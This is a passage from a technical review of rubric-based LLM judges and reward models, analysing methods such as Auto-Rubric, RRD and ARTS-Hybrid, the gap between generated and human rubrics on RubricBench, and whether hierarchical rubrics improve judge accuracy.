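Xie and colleagues correctly describe their result as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data (26 million divided by 70 is about 371,000). The conclusion that preferences are highly compressible is harder to justify.

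With no rubric or preference pairs, the Qwen3-8B judge averages 81.84% over the four tests, 0.14 points below the Skywork reward model, which was trained on 26 million pairs and averages 81.98%. On RM-Bench, the unguided judge is 4.3 points ahead of Skywork. The 70 pairs therefore account only for the improvement over the unguided judge, which is substantial on RewardBench 2 and small on RM-Bench.

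The count of 70 also leaves out what the judge learned beforehand. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B to follow instructions and reason about text, and a judge that writes out its reasoning can use those abilities directly, with the rubric guiding them. Skywork's model starts from the same base, but it has to learn a new skill, expressing quality as a single number.

The count also omits other help. In the main experiments, the 8-billion-parameter judge used rubrics written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The first version's drafting prompt also included human experts' written criticisms of the answers, which contain far more information than a label. Xie and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B as the writer after comparing three models' rubrics on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, two of the tests on which they then report results, so those scores probably slightly overstate performance on new data.

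The judge takes more computation to run than a reward model. It must read the rubric and generate text for each judgement, while a reward model reads each answer once and returns a number. The published protocol also takes a vote over ten judgements on RewardBench 2 and over five on RewardBench and JudgeBench, with a single judgement on RM-Bench. Voting doesn't explain the rubric's benefit, because the judge with the rubric still scores six to seven points higher on RewardBench 2 than an unguided judge given the same number of votes. But training may need millions of scores, so the extra computation could make the judge the more expensive choice there, even though it needs less preference data.

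The two systems' RewardBench 2 scores may also have been calculated differently. For Qwen3-32B with the rubric, Xie and colleagues report an overall score of 82.27%, which gives larger sections more weight. Malik and colleagues, who made the test, average the six sections equally, which would give 79.4%. If Skywork's 78.20% follows their rule, it isn't directly comparable with Qwen3-8B's 80.91%. The choice of rule changes Qwen3-32B's score by 2.9 points, slightly more than Qwen3-8B's 2.7-point lead over Skywork. The rubric still improves scores when sections are weighted equally, and for Qwen3-32B the gain rises from 6.7 points to 8.5.

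Two other comparisons in Xie and colleagues' results weaken the case for their particular method. ICAI comes within 0.15 points of Auto-Rubric with the 8-billion-parameter judge and beats it with the 14-billion-parameter one, so small samples work for more than one way of learning criteria, and the coding rate isn't essential to the result. The best trained reward model averages 90.93%, higher than even Qwen3-235B with a learned rubric. Xie and colleagues describe the fully trained systems as the upper bound on performance.

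### Later tests and criticism

Other researchers have obtained much lower scores from the same judge without a rubric. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B alone scored 79.7% on RewardBench and 74.7% on RM-Bench, compared with Xie and colleagues' 92.93% and 86.90%. Liu, Yan and colleagues then trained a model on 3,000 examples to write a rubric for each pair, and with its rubrics the judge reached 90.4% and 86.1%. Those scores are more than ten points above their own baseline on each test but slightly below Xie and colleagues' baseline. The two baselines differ by more than the rubrics added, which might be due to different prompts, different numbers of votes or more room for reasoning.

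The same work provides some evidence that rubrics can be compressed. Liu, Yan and colleagues took an existing dataset where most examples had at least seven criteria, deleted criteria at random, and retrained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 95.65% by at most 0.42 points. Many of the criteria were evidently redundant, although the test used rubrics for single prompts and a model trained on them.

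The closest thing to an outside replication concerns images. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, adapted Auto-Rubric to judge pictures generated from text, as a baseline for a method of their own. Their method also learns a general rubric, from 256 pairs, but it selects criteria by how well they predict the labels. For each criterion $j$ and pair $i$, a judge estimates the probability that each image meets the criterion, and $\Delta s_{ij}$ is the difference between the two estimates. The method then chooses weights $w_j$ by minimising

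$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\Big(z_i \sum_j w_j\, \Delta s_{ij}\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if people preferred the first image and −1 if they preferred the second. The second term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with a weighted rubric score as the reward. The first term charges for every unit of weight, which pushes the weights of useless or redundant criteria to zero. After each round, a model examines pairs that the current rubric ranks wrongly and proposes criteria to fix them.

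Kao and colleagues compared the methods on MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences that covers images. Each range shows the results of rubrics learned from two datasets.

| Judge | No rubric, images side by side | Adapted Auto-Rubric | AutoRubric-T2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 57.0–57.5% | 62.4–62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 58.8–63.4% | 65.4–67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 58.6–63.8% | 70.8–71.4% |

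In every row, adapted Auto-Rubric does worse than no rubric. But the comparison puts Auto-Rubric at a disadvantage, because the judges with rubrics scored each image separately, and Auto-Rubric was designed for text that a judge compares side by side. When the unguided judges also score images separately, and a tie counts as half a win, they get 58.0%, 56.9% and 62.1%. Against those figures, adapted Auto-Rubric is slightly worse with the smallest judge, better with the middle one, and better or worse with Gemini depending on the dataset. The researchers were also testing a rival to their own method. Their results show that Auto-Rubric can fail when the material and the scoring format change, but they don't refute the findings on text.

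*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends this approach more directly to multimodal generation. Its method drafts five candidate rubrics for each pair, keeps those that pass verification and merges them into one structured rubric. During training, the answer the judge prefers receives a fixed positive reward and the other receives a fixed negative one.

A broader criticism applies to any method that learns a list of criteria. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), including Findeis, argue that a list of principles isn't yet a rule for deciding, because it doesn't settle what to do when two principles conflict or which ones apply to a given prompt. To measure the effect, they kept the principles fixed and changed only how they were combined. A judge that read the whole list and a majority vote over the separate principles chose the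 same answer on just 73% of pairs, averaged over three datasets and six model set-ups.

Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the principles with ICAI+, which drops weak candidates early and rewrites borderline ones using pairs on which they succeed and fail. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78%. Individual principles applied to more pairs and were more often right, but the judge's overall agreement with human labels rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

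A survey suggests that people also judge single criteria differently from whole sets. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares ICAI's principles with others grounded in people's reasons and values. When participants rated the principles one by one, they showed no significant preference for either source. Factuality ranked tenth of the 20 principles in those ratings, but it was an important factor when participants chose between complete sets.

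## How is a rubric tree written for a single task, and how good is it?

Auto-Rubric produces one rubric for all prompts, whereas top-down methods usually write a new one for each prompt. A language model starts from "a good answer", splits it into dimensions, and keeps splitting until a judge can score each piece separately. For the question about taking two medicines together, the first split might give safety and background, and the second might divide each of those into separate checks. Published methods differ mainly in how they choose what to split, which splits they reject, and when they stop.

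### HD-Eval

*HD-EVAL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early version, builds one tree for a whole type of task, such as summarisation, so every summary is scored on the same criteria. GPT-4 splits the task into criteria and scores each text from 0 to 5 on each criterion, given the parent criterion as context. A small regression model, the aggregator, then learns to predict human experts' scores from GPT-4's.

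The method also uses the aggregator to choose which criteria to split. It shuffles one criterion's scores among the texts and measures how much worse the aggregator's predictions become. It then splits the criteria that matter most to the predictions into up to four children each. The trees have at most three layers.

For summaries, a single GPT-4 score had a correlation of 0.54 with human scores. HD-Eval raised this to 0.58 with one layer of criteria, 0.61 with two and 0.62 with three. For conversations, one layer did worse than the single score (0.54 against 0.57), but three layers reached 0.62. Replacing the fitted aggregator with a plain average lowered the correlation for summaries to 0.56, a bigger loss than removing the two lower layers. Much of HD-Eval's advantage on summaries therefore came from fitting the weights to human scores. It used half of each dataset for this fitting, but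 a rubric for a single new prompt has no human scores to fit.

### Splitting what too many answers satisfy

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which uses sample answers instead of human scores. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes criteria. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the model splits it because it is too broad to separate the answers. One filter discards criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and another discards near-duplicates. The process stops after 15 rejections, by which time a typical rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to 20.

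The result is a flat list of criteria, weighted to reduce double counting where they overlap. RRD estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the criteria's verdicts and weights the criteria by $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose three criteria each have a variance of 1, two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The overlapping pair gets weights of about 0.745 each, and the third gets 1. The pair still has a combined weight of 1.49, so some double counting remains.

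Shen and colleagues tested RRD on JudgeBench with two judges, each of which also wrote its own rubrics.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| RRD, overlap-adjusted weights | 73.3% | 64.8% |

Both judges did worse with rubrics written from the prompt alone than with no rubric. For GPT-4o, most of the recovery came from showing the rubric writer sample answers, before any recursive splitting. Half of those samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when GPT-4o wrote them all, RRD's best result fell to 62.3%. JudgeBench questions have objectively correct answers, so the rubric writer may partly have been copying solutions from a stronger model.

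### Qworld

Qworld, also from 2026, makes the tree wider as well as deeper. According to *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026), it divides a question into scenarios and perspectives for evaluating an answer, then recursively develops detailed criteria under them. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods using two evaluator models. Both rated Qworld's rubrics the most redundant, and one also rated them the best for coverage.

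### ARTS-Hybrid, step by step

Qian and colleagues call their own method Adaptive Rubric Tree Search with Hybrid refinement, or ARTS-Hybrid. It starts from a root, overall response quality, which earns no points itself. A model rates the importance $I(v)$ of every unprocessed node $v$ from 1 to 5, and the search takes the node with the highest priority:

$$P(v) = I(v)\,\gamma^{d_v}, \qquad \gamma = 0.85,$$

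where $d_v$ is the node's depth. A node of importance 5 at depth 2 has priority 3.61, just ahead of one of importance 4 at depth 1, which has 3.40. The search therefore favours broad nodes but will follow an important branch downwards first. This order matters because the tree can have at most 16 leaves and three levels.

If the chosen node is a single requirement that a judge can assess on its own, it becomes a leaf. Otherwise the model drafts possible children and combines them into several alternative splits. A semantic filter rejects any split that fails to cover the parent or whose children are unclear, irrelevant, overlapping or impossible to judge separately.

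The surviving splits go through calibration on six sample answers. Three models of different strength write two each, under instructions to produce strong, medium or weak work. Two judges then estimate the probability $p$ that each answer meets each child criterion, which takes twelve estimates per child. For each answer and judge, the method combines the estimates for the children in a split $C$ into

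$$z = \Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} p_c^{-8}\Big)^{-1/8}.$$

This value stays close to the lowest estimate. Two children at 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.33, where a plain average would give 0.60. The method chooses the split with the highest value of

$$J(C) = 0.25\,D + 0.30\,A + 0.45\,S - \lambda R.$$

- $D$, discrimination, is the variance of $z$ across the six answers, averaged over the judges.
- $A$, agreement, is higher when both judges give the same answer similar estimates on the same child.
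- $S$, stability, is higher when $z$ varies by a similar amount under both judges.
- $R$, redundancy, is the highest rank correlation between any two children's scores, with $\lambda$ set to 0.05 or 0.10.

Although $S$ has the largest weight in this formula, it affects the total least. Its definition keeps it so close to 1 that it changes the total by less than 0.02, while each of the other terms can change it by 0.05 or more. In practice, calibration mostly selects splits that separate the answers, get consistent verdicts and avoid repetition.

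The semantic filter comes first because calibration cannot detect irrelevant criteria. In a preliminary experiment that used calibration without the filter to choose among revised criteria, 18% of the chosen criteria were semantically invalid.

When the search ends, up to two rounds of repair add missing requirements and remove duplicates across the whole tree. A model then rates each leaf's importance from 1 to 5, and each leaf's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings. Qian and colleagues set weights directly at the leaves because passing them down through the branches had brought no gain in their tests. The final score is therefore a weighted sum of the leaf scores.

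### Accuracy against simpler methods

The comparison uses Zhipu's GLM-4.7-Flash both to write the rubrics and to judge the answers. "One pass" means the rubric was written from the prompt alone, and "Answers seen" means it was written after reading the answers under comparison. Chat and Chat-Hard are from RewardBench. Focus and Precise IF, which tests exact instruction-following, are from RewardBench 2.

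| Benchmark | No rubric | One pass | Answers seen | Qworld | ARTS-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 58.6% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
| RM-Bench Chat | 61.2% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| Chat | 87.2% | 82.4% | 86.9% | 81.3% | 89.4% |
| Chat-Hard | 58.1% | 64.5% | 59.9% | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| Precise IF | 52.9% | 56.3% | 55.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Focus | 79.8% | 80.3% | 84.4% | 83.0% | 85.6% |

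ARTS-Hybrid scores highest on five of the six benchmarks and beats the judge without a rubric on all six, by 4.2 points on average. Some margins are tiny. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the judge gets four more right with ARTS-Hybrid than without a rubric, and two more than with Qworld. A one-pass rubric makes the judge less accurate on three of the six benchmarks, so careful construction sometimes only recovers the accuracy that a poor rubric loses.

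The semantic filter contributes more than calibration and takes less compute. Removing the filter lowered the judge's score by 14 points on RM-Bench Chat, to chance level, and by 1 to 9 points on three other tests. Removing calibration lowered the score by 6 points on RM-Bench Chat and by about 1 point on JudgeBench and Precise IF, but raised it slightly on Focus.

### How far generated rubrics fall short of human ones

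Unlike these comparisons, RubricBench shows how good a rubric could be, because each of its pairs comes with a human-written one. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the checks they agreed on, usually four to six. The pairs cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction-following and safety.

Zhang and colleagues held the judge and its instructions fixed and changed only the source of the rubric.

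| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

On average, a judge's own rubric adds 6 points to its accuracy, and a human rubric adds another 26. The gap between the two rubrics is 22 to 28 points for every judge, so these models are much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because RubricBench selects pairs for misleading polish and unstated requirements.

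Specialised methods for writing rubrics did little better than using no rubric. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, OpenRubric reached 58.1%, Auto-Rubric 56.8% and RocketEval 56.6%, compared with 56.4% for no rubric. Auto-Rubric's rubrics averaged 13.2 items, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues had it write a separate rubric for each prompt. If so, its result is weak evidence about the fixed general rubric that Xie and colleagues proposed.

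The generated rubrics also differed from the human ones in content. Criterion recall, the share of human checks that a generated rubric recovers, was 40% for Auto-Rubric and ranged from 26% to 54% across five methods. CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria that people have chosen, had the highest recall. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched no human check. Zhang and colleagues call these items hallucinations, but that term is too strong because a short list of essentials can omit a sensible requirement.

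One prompt in the benchmark asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked. The same reversal occurred on most safety prompts when Gemini 3 Flash used OpenRubric's criteria. It was right on only 25% of them, compared with 50% for random guessing. With human criteria that spell out when to refuse, it was right on 91%.

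Extra computation at test time didn't improve accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Resampling mostly returns requirements that the model had already generated. Repeated rounds of revision changed either judge's accuracy by about a point at most. Human checks helped much more. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two checks drawn at random from the human rubric, well above its accuracy with any number of generated checks, and 85.3% with eight.

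Later work confirms that refining a model's own criteria helps little on this benchmark. On 750 of the pairs, Qian and colleagues found that semantic filtering plus calibration raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.9%. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reran RRD in *Support Vector Rubrics*, and it scored 57.6%, while the same judge scored 59.0% with a rubric it wrote in one pass. They were testing a rival method, which learns criteria from about 37,000 preference pairs and comes within 0.3 points of human rubrics. Deng and colleagues instead gave the rubric writer 917 of the benchmark's human rubrics to adapt. This raised accuracy on 230 held-out prompts from 47.1% to 53.3%, closing 22% of the gap.

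### Editing answers to compare two rubrics

Matching criteria by meaning can't show whether improving an answer by one rubric also improves it by another. Skalnes, Price and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (October 2026). Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question, then edited its answer as little as possible to pass, or to fail, every criterion in one rubric. A judge scored the original and edited answers against the other rubric.

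Transfer is the net number of criteria in the other rubric that changed in the same direction, divided by the number that could have. If an answer fails five expert criteria and the edited version fails four, transfer is 20%.

Editing an answer to fail one rubric also made it worse on the other, but editing it to pass one rubric mostly did not improve it on the other. Answers edited to fail a generated rubric lost 55 to 70% of the expert criteria they had met, and answers edited to fail the expert rubric lost 40 to 65% of the generated criteria they had met. Answers edited to pass every criterion in Opus 5's rubrics gained 11% of the expert criteria they had been missing, and for the other two models' rubrics the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Answers edited to pass the expert rubric clearly improved only on Qwen's rubrics.

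The size of the edits explains part of this asymmetry. Making an answer fail a whole rubric cut it to between 42% and 62% of its original length, and removing that much text would hurt an answer under almost any rubric. Edits that made an answer fail a single criterion kept 92% of its length, which avoids most of this problem, and the asymmetry remained. Fixing a generated criterion that the answer had failed had no effect on the expert rubric score in 82 to 87% of cases, compared with 47 to 57% for breaking one it had met. However, even these single-criterion edits changed about twice as many words when they made an answer worse as when they improved it.

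A likely reason is that a strong model's first answer already meets the criteria another model would write, and the expert criteria it misses are also missing from the generated rubric. This evidence suggests that a generated rubric can help detect when answers get worse, but it is a doubtful guide to improving good answers. The experiment covers only one field, and its single round of editing only roughly approximates training.

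### Missing content and poor organisation

A rubric's content is deficient when its criteria omit something that matters. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gives the example of a user in labour at a small rural health post who asks what to do about complications. The physicians' 14 criteria include raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and massaging the uterus if there is heavy bleeding after the birth. Qwen3-14B, given only the question, wrote ten criteria about urgency, transfer and warning signs. An answer could meet all ten without mentioning either measure, and regrouping or reweighting the criteria would not change that. The missing interest rate and the missing grounds for refusal are also deficiencies of content.

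Five of the same ten criteria also have the wrong sign. They describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, but carry negative points. The positive points total 17 and the negative points total −17, so an answer that meets every criterion scores zero. Correcting the signs would fix this and requires no medical knowledge.

A rubric's content can improve while its organisation gets worse. When Dhole and Agichtein showed the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, the share of expert criteria without a close match fell from 56% to 41%, but near-duplicates rose from 13% to 17% of all pairs of criteria. Some rubrics rewarded advice to transfer the patient and also penalised its absence, which counts one requirement twice.

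Rubrics, including human ones, can also be poorly organised because they don't show which checks matter most. One RubricBench prompt asks for a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge noted that both answers failed the NFL requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five checks. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some checks as binding or giving them explicit weights. Such repairs to human rubrics could raise most judges' scores on RubricBench by at most 15 to 18 points, and some of the errors behind that figure reflect debatable labels. The gap between generated and human rubrics is larger and mostly due to differences in content. Building a rubric as a tree can narrow this gap only if splitting a dimension leads the model to add a requirement it would otherwise have left out.

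## Does the hierarchy itself make a judge more accurate?

ARTS-Hybrid builds its rubrics as trees, but it also filters the criteria for meaning and tests them on sample answers, so its lead over one-pass rubrics can't be attributed to the tree alone. A hierarchy could help at three stages. Working through dimensions might help the rubric writer find requirements it would otherwise miss. The name of a dimension might help a judge understand a check. The branches might also provide better weights for combining the verdicts into a score.

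Qian and colleagues tested each stage separately. They used 1,500 prompts, half from HealthBench and half from RubricBench, and sorted by hand each prompt's expert-written checks into a tree.

### Finding criteria

In the first test, GLM-4.7-Flash wrote criteria from the prompt alone. For a flat rubric, it listed them all in one call. For a tree, it split overall quality into two to eight branches, then either kept each branch as a single check or split it again. A second model measured criterion recall, the share of expert checks that the generated rubric fully covered.

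A tree takes many more calls to the generator than a list, so as a control, the researchers ran the flat prompt the same number of times as the tree and averaged the results.

| Model measuring recall | Flat, one run | Flat, average of matched runs | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.17% | 56.78% | 57.39% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.11% | 41.13% | 43.90% |

With equal numbers of calls, the tree's recall is 0.61 points higher when DeepSeek measures it and 2.77 points higher when Llama does. That is one extra expert check in about 160 or one in about 36, respectively. The two models' recall measurements for the same trees differ by more than 13 points, so the result depends far more on which model measures recall than on how the criteria were generated.

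The control is also weaker than it sounds because it averages repeated runs of the flat method. That average has the same expected value as a single run, so the flat method gets no credit for its extra calls. A developer with the same budget could instead merge the lists and delete duplicates. The merged list would cover at least as many expert checks as the best single run, but nobody has compared a tree with such a list. For DeepSeek, the matched runs average 4.6 points more than the single run, when the two should be about equal. Either something else differed between them, or the measurements vary by more than the tree's lead.

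The tree's advantage is more consistent on novelty, which Qian and colleagues define as the share of generated criteria that are sensible and relevant but absent from the expert rubric. Novelty is 11.46% for the tree and 9.16% for the matched flat runs as judged by DeepSeek, and 27.49% and 25.09% as judged by Llama. Trees do seem to lead the generator to some new requirements, but these may not make verdicts more accurate, since the experts had left them out.

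### Understanding a check

To test whether a hierarchy helps the judge, the researchers revised reference answers until they met every expert check, then made small edits to break chosen checks. In the earlier question about two medicines, deleting the advice to ask a pharmacist would break one safety check and leave the others intact. The researchers marked each edited answer again and kept it only if the intended checks had changed and no others had. This left 1,498 answers with one broken check, 1,482 with several broken checks in one dimension, and 1,409 with broken checks in different dimensions.

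The judge then had to find the broken checks under one of three conditions:

- Flat: it marked each check without seeing any dimensions.
- Routed: it worked down from the top of the tree, picked the branches that might contain a violation, and marked only the checks in those branches.
- Path: it marked every check, and saw each one together with the dimensions above it.

The judge scored a point for an answer only by naming all the broken checks and no others. Under this exact-match rule, a judge that is right on 90% of checks, with independent errors, gets a ten-check rubric completely right only 35% of the time.

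| Judge | Broken checks | Flat | Routed | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | One | 26.84% | 26.78% | 30.77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Several, one dimension | 11.67% | 10.73% | 12.21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Several, different dimensions | 23.92% | 16.44% | 28.18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | One | 33.91% | 32.35% | 37.25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Several, one dimension | 14.17% | 13.73% | 16.46% |
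| Llama 3.1 405B | Several, different dimensions | 40.60% | 38.45% | 41.94% |

Routing lost to flat judging in all six settings, by as much as 7.48 points. The reason is that one mistake at a parent hides every violation below it. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the dimensions that contain a violation and, once it looks inside a dimension, 90% of the broken checks there. Its chances of finding every violation are then:

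| Broken checks | Flat | Routed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Three in one dimension | 0.9³ = 0.73 | 0.9 × 0.9³ = 0.66 |
| One in each of three dimensions | 0.9³ = 0.73 | (0.9 × 0.9)³ = 0.53 |

When all three violations are in one dimension, the flat judge misses all of them once in a thousand answers, and the routed judge about once in ten. Routing reduces accuracy most when the violations are in different dimensions, because the judge has to open three branches correctly. In the experiment, too, both judges lost the most accuracy in that setting. The other losses were smaller than this calculation suggests, probably because a judge that skips a branch can't raise a false alarm in it, and exact match penalises false alarms as well as misses.

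Showing the path beat flat judging in all six settings, by 0.54 to 4.26 points and by 2.6 on average. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the hierarchy, since the checks are the same and only the headings are added. The gain per check is smaller than the gain in exact match. If a rubric has ten checks and errors are independent, raising exact match from 26.84% to 30.77% requires accuracy on each check to rise from about 87.7% to 88.9%. The headings were also good because people had sorted the checks by hand, and a model's own headings might help less.

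A longer prompt might help a judge regardless of its headings. To check this, Qian and colleagues replaced the intermediate dimensions with unrelated ones from the same depth. They ran this control on two random samples, each containing half of the answers for which they could construct such a path. Two judges, three kinds of edit and two samples gave twelve comparisons. The judges did better with the correct path in eleven of them, and its average advantage across all twelve was 1.1 points.

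That is evidence that the meaning of the headings matters, but it doesn't explain all of the gain. In the single-violation setting, DeepSeek scored 3.93 points higher with paths than without. Shuffling the paths lowered its score by 0.13 points (one answer) in one sample and raised it by 0.27 in the other, so correct headings can hardly be the source of that improvement. The path prompt also includes an instruction to consider each check's intended scope and the evidence it requires, which may have helped by itself.

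The other checks in a rubric are another kind of context, which Rao and Callison-Burch remove by judging each check in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares separate calls with marking the whole rubric in one call. On RiceChem, a set of university chemistry answers with human grades, the single call changed the accuracy of three judges by −0.9, +0.7 and +2.2 points, and all three 95% intervals include zero. Seeing the other checks made no clear difference on these short answers.

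### Combining the verdicts

For the last stage, Qian and colleagues kept the checks and verdicts fixed and changed the weights. The flat version weighted each check by its rated importance, as ARTS-Hybrid does, and the tree version set weights within the hierarchy. They also tried each version with RRD's adjustment for overlapping criteria. The table shows the percentage of preference pairs each scheme ranked correctly.

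| Weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat, adjusted for overlap | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree, adjusted for overlap | 72.53% | 71.33% |

Tree aggregation scored 0.60 points lower than flat aggregation with one judge and 1.67 points lower with the other. A small difference is expected because a tree of weighted averages is equivalent to a flat weighted sum, so the experiment only compares two ways of choosing the weights.

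A hierarchy can do more if its branches combine results by rules other than averaging. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a model turns each rubric into a small program before any answer arrives. The program might average factuality and completeness, then cap the result if a safety check fails. The judge supplies the verdicts, and the program combines them in a fixed order and converts the result to a score from 1 to 5.

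The researchers compared this with a flat weighted sum of the same verdicts on four datasets, averaging over six runs. The first pair of columns shows how often the score matched the reference score exactly, and the second pair shows how often it came within one point.

| Dataset | Flat, exact | Graph, exact | Flat, within one | Graph, within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 44.26% | 50.05% | 77.03% | 78.75% |
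| HelpSteer2 | 40.49% | 43.75% | 82.43% | 80.81% |
| BiGGen | 41.91% | 44.51% | 80.93% | 80.49% |
| SummEval Relevance | 32.96% | 33.32% | 85.74% | 86.75% |

The gains in exact matches range from 0.36 to 5.79 points. The graph's scores had standard deviations of 0.45 to 0.84 points between runs, so only the gain on SummEval is small enough to be noise. These gains are the best evidence that structure can improve a score when the verdicts stay the same.

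It is less clear that the grouping caused the improvement, because the graph version also changes how the final score is rounded. Suppose two answers have raw scores of 3.4 and 4.4. One rounding rule gives them 3 and 4, and another gives them 4 and 5. The two rules can differ greatly in how often they exactly match the reference scores without changing which answer ranks higher. The ranking barely changed. Its correlation with the reference ranking rose by 0.010 on UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA, fell by 0.019 on HelpSteer2 and changed less on the other two. For preference judgements and GRPO, the order of the answers matters more than the exact score.

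Chen, Mu and colleagues also tested preference pairs from RubricBench, giving every method the human-written checks. The graph chose the preferred answer on 83.62% of pairs, compared with 83.35% for the best alternative, a judge that applies the rubric in a single comparison. The difference is about half the graph's standard deviation between runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports larger effects from grouping when a policy trains against the score, but the answers in this test were fixed, so no policy could adapt to the scoring rule.

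### Auto-Rubric's flat list

Xie and colleagues tested the hierarchy as a whole. Their judge reads the entire rubric and picks an answer, so any benefit could come from clearer checks, better weighing or both. With a flat list, Qwen3-32B as judge scored 81.14% on RewardBench 2 and 87.41% on RM-Bench. With the hierarchical rubric, it scored 1.13 and 0.70 points higher.

Most of the rubric's benefit doesn't depend on the hierarchy. On RewardBench 2, the full rubric raises the unguided judge's score by 6.7 points, and the flat list alone raises it by 5.6. On RM-Bench, the full rubric adds 2.4 points and the flat list adds 1.7.

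Whether the remaining gains could be chance depends on how much scores vary between runs. Xie and colleagues repeated the full method five times with different preference pairs, and its scores had standard deviations of 0.35 points on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on RM-Bench. If the flat version's scores vary as much as the hierarchical version's, and independently of them, the difference between the two has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.49 and 0.31 points. Each gain is then about 2.3 standard deviations.

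That makes pure chance an unlikely but not negligible explanation. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could be more than twice as large. The researchers repeated only the hierarchical version. They also calculated its gains from a run that scored slightly above the five-run average, and using the average would reduce the gains to 1.01 and 0.64 points. But if both versions started from the same criteria, they would share much of the variation, and the difference between them would be more reliable than this calculation suggests. The two benchmarks aren't independent confirmations, because both used the same judge and apparently the same pair of rubrics.

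Even if the gain were certain, it would not show that grouping caused it. The description of the method suggests that the flat list is the set of about 60 criteria that Auto-Rubric merges in its last step. If so, the hierarchical rubric is also shorter, has fewer overlaps and uses more general wording, any of which could help a judge. A fair test would delete only the five headings, shuffle the 20 checks and repeat the comparison with several judges.

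### What the lower level adds

The evidence that concrete checks help is stronger when a two-level rubric is compared with a bare list of dimensions. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) describes rubrics for ranking sets of results in Yuanbao Search, a Chinese search service. On 2,000 pairs, the model's choices agreed with people's 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with the full one. Removing the fine sub-criteria lowered agreement to 74.3%, which is nearly half of the rubric's benefit. Removing the weights lowered it by only 0.3 points. The sub-criteria contain requirements that the broader criteria lack, so removing them changes the rubric's content, and the grouping itself may have no effect on the result.

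Dhole and Agichtein compared levels of detail on HealthBench by giving judges five broad qualities, 37 criteria shared by many prompts, or the physicians' checks for the particular prompt. Judges from the Qwen family were best at separating good answers from bad ones when they used the prompt-specific checks. With broad criteria, they often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced ties. But the test favours specific checks. A model wrote the bad answers by following rubrics for other prompts, so they would naturally fail checks written for this one. The experiment also tested each level as a separate rubric and never combined them.

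A judge can benefit from detailed requirements without giving a verdict on each one. In the preliminary PaperBench experiment with merged branches, the judge still received the text of the requirements. Starace and colleagues describe the judge's loss in performance as slight when they merged everything below the third level.

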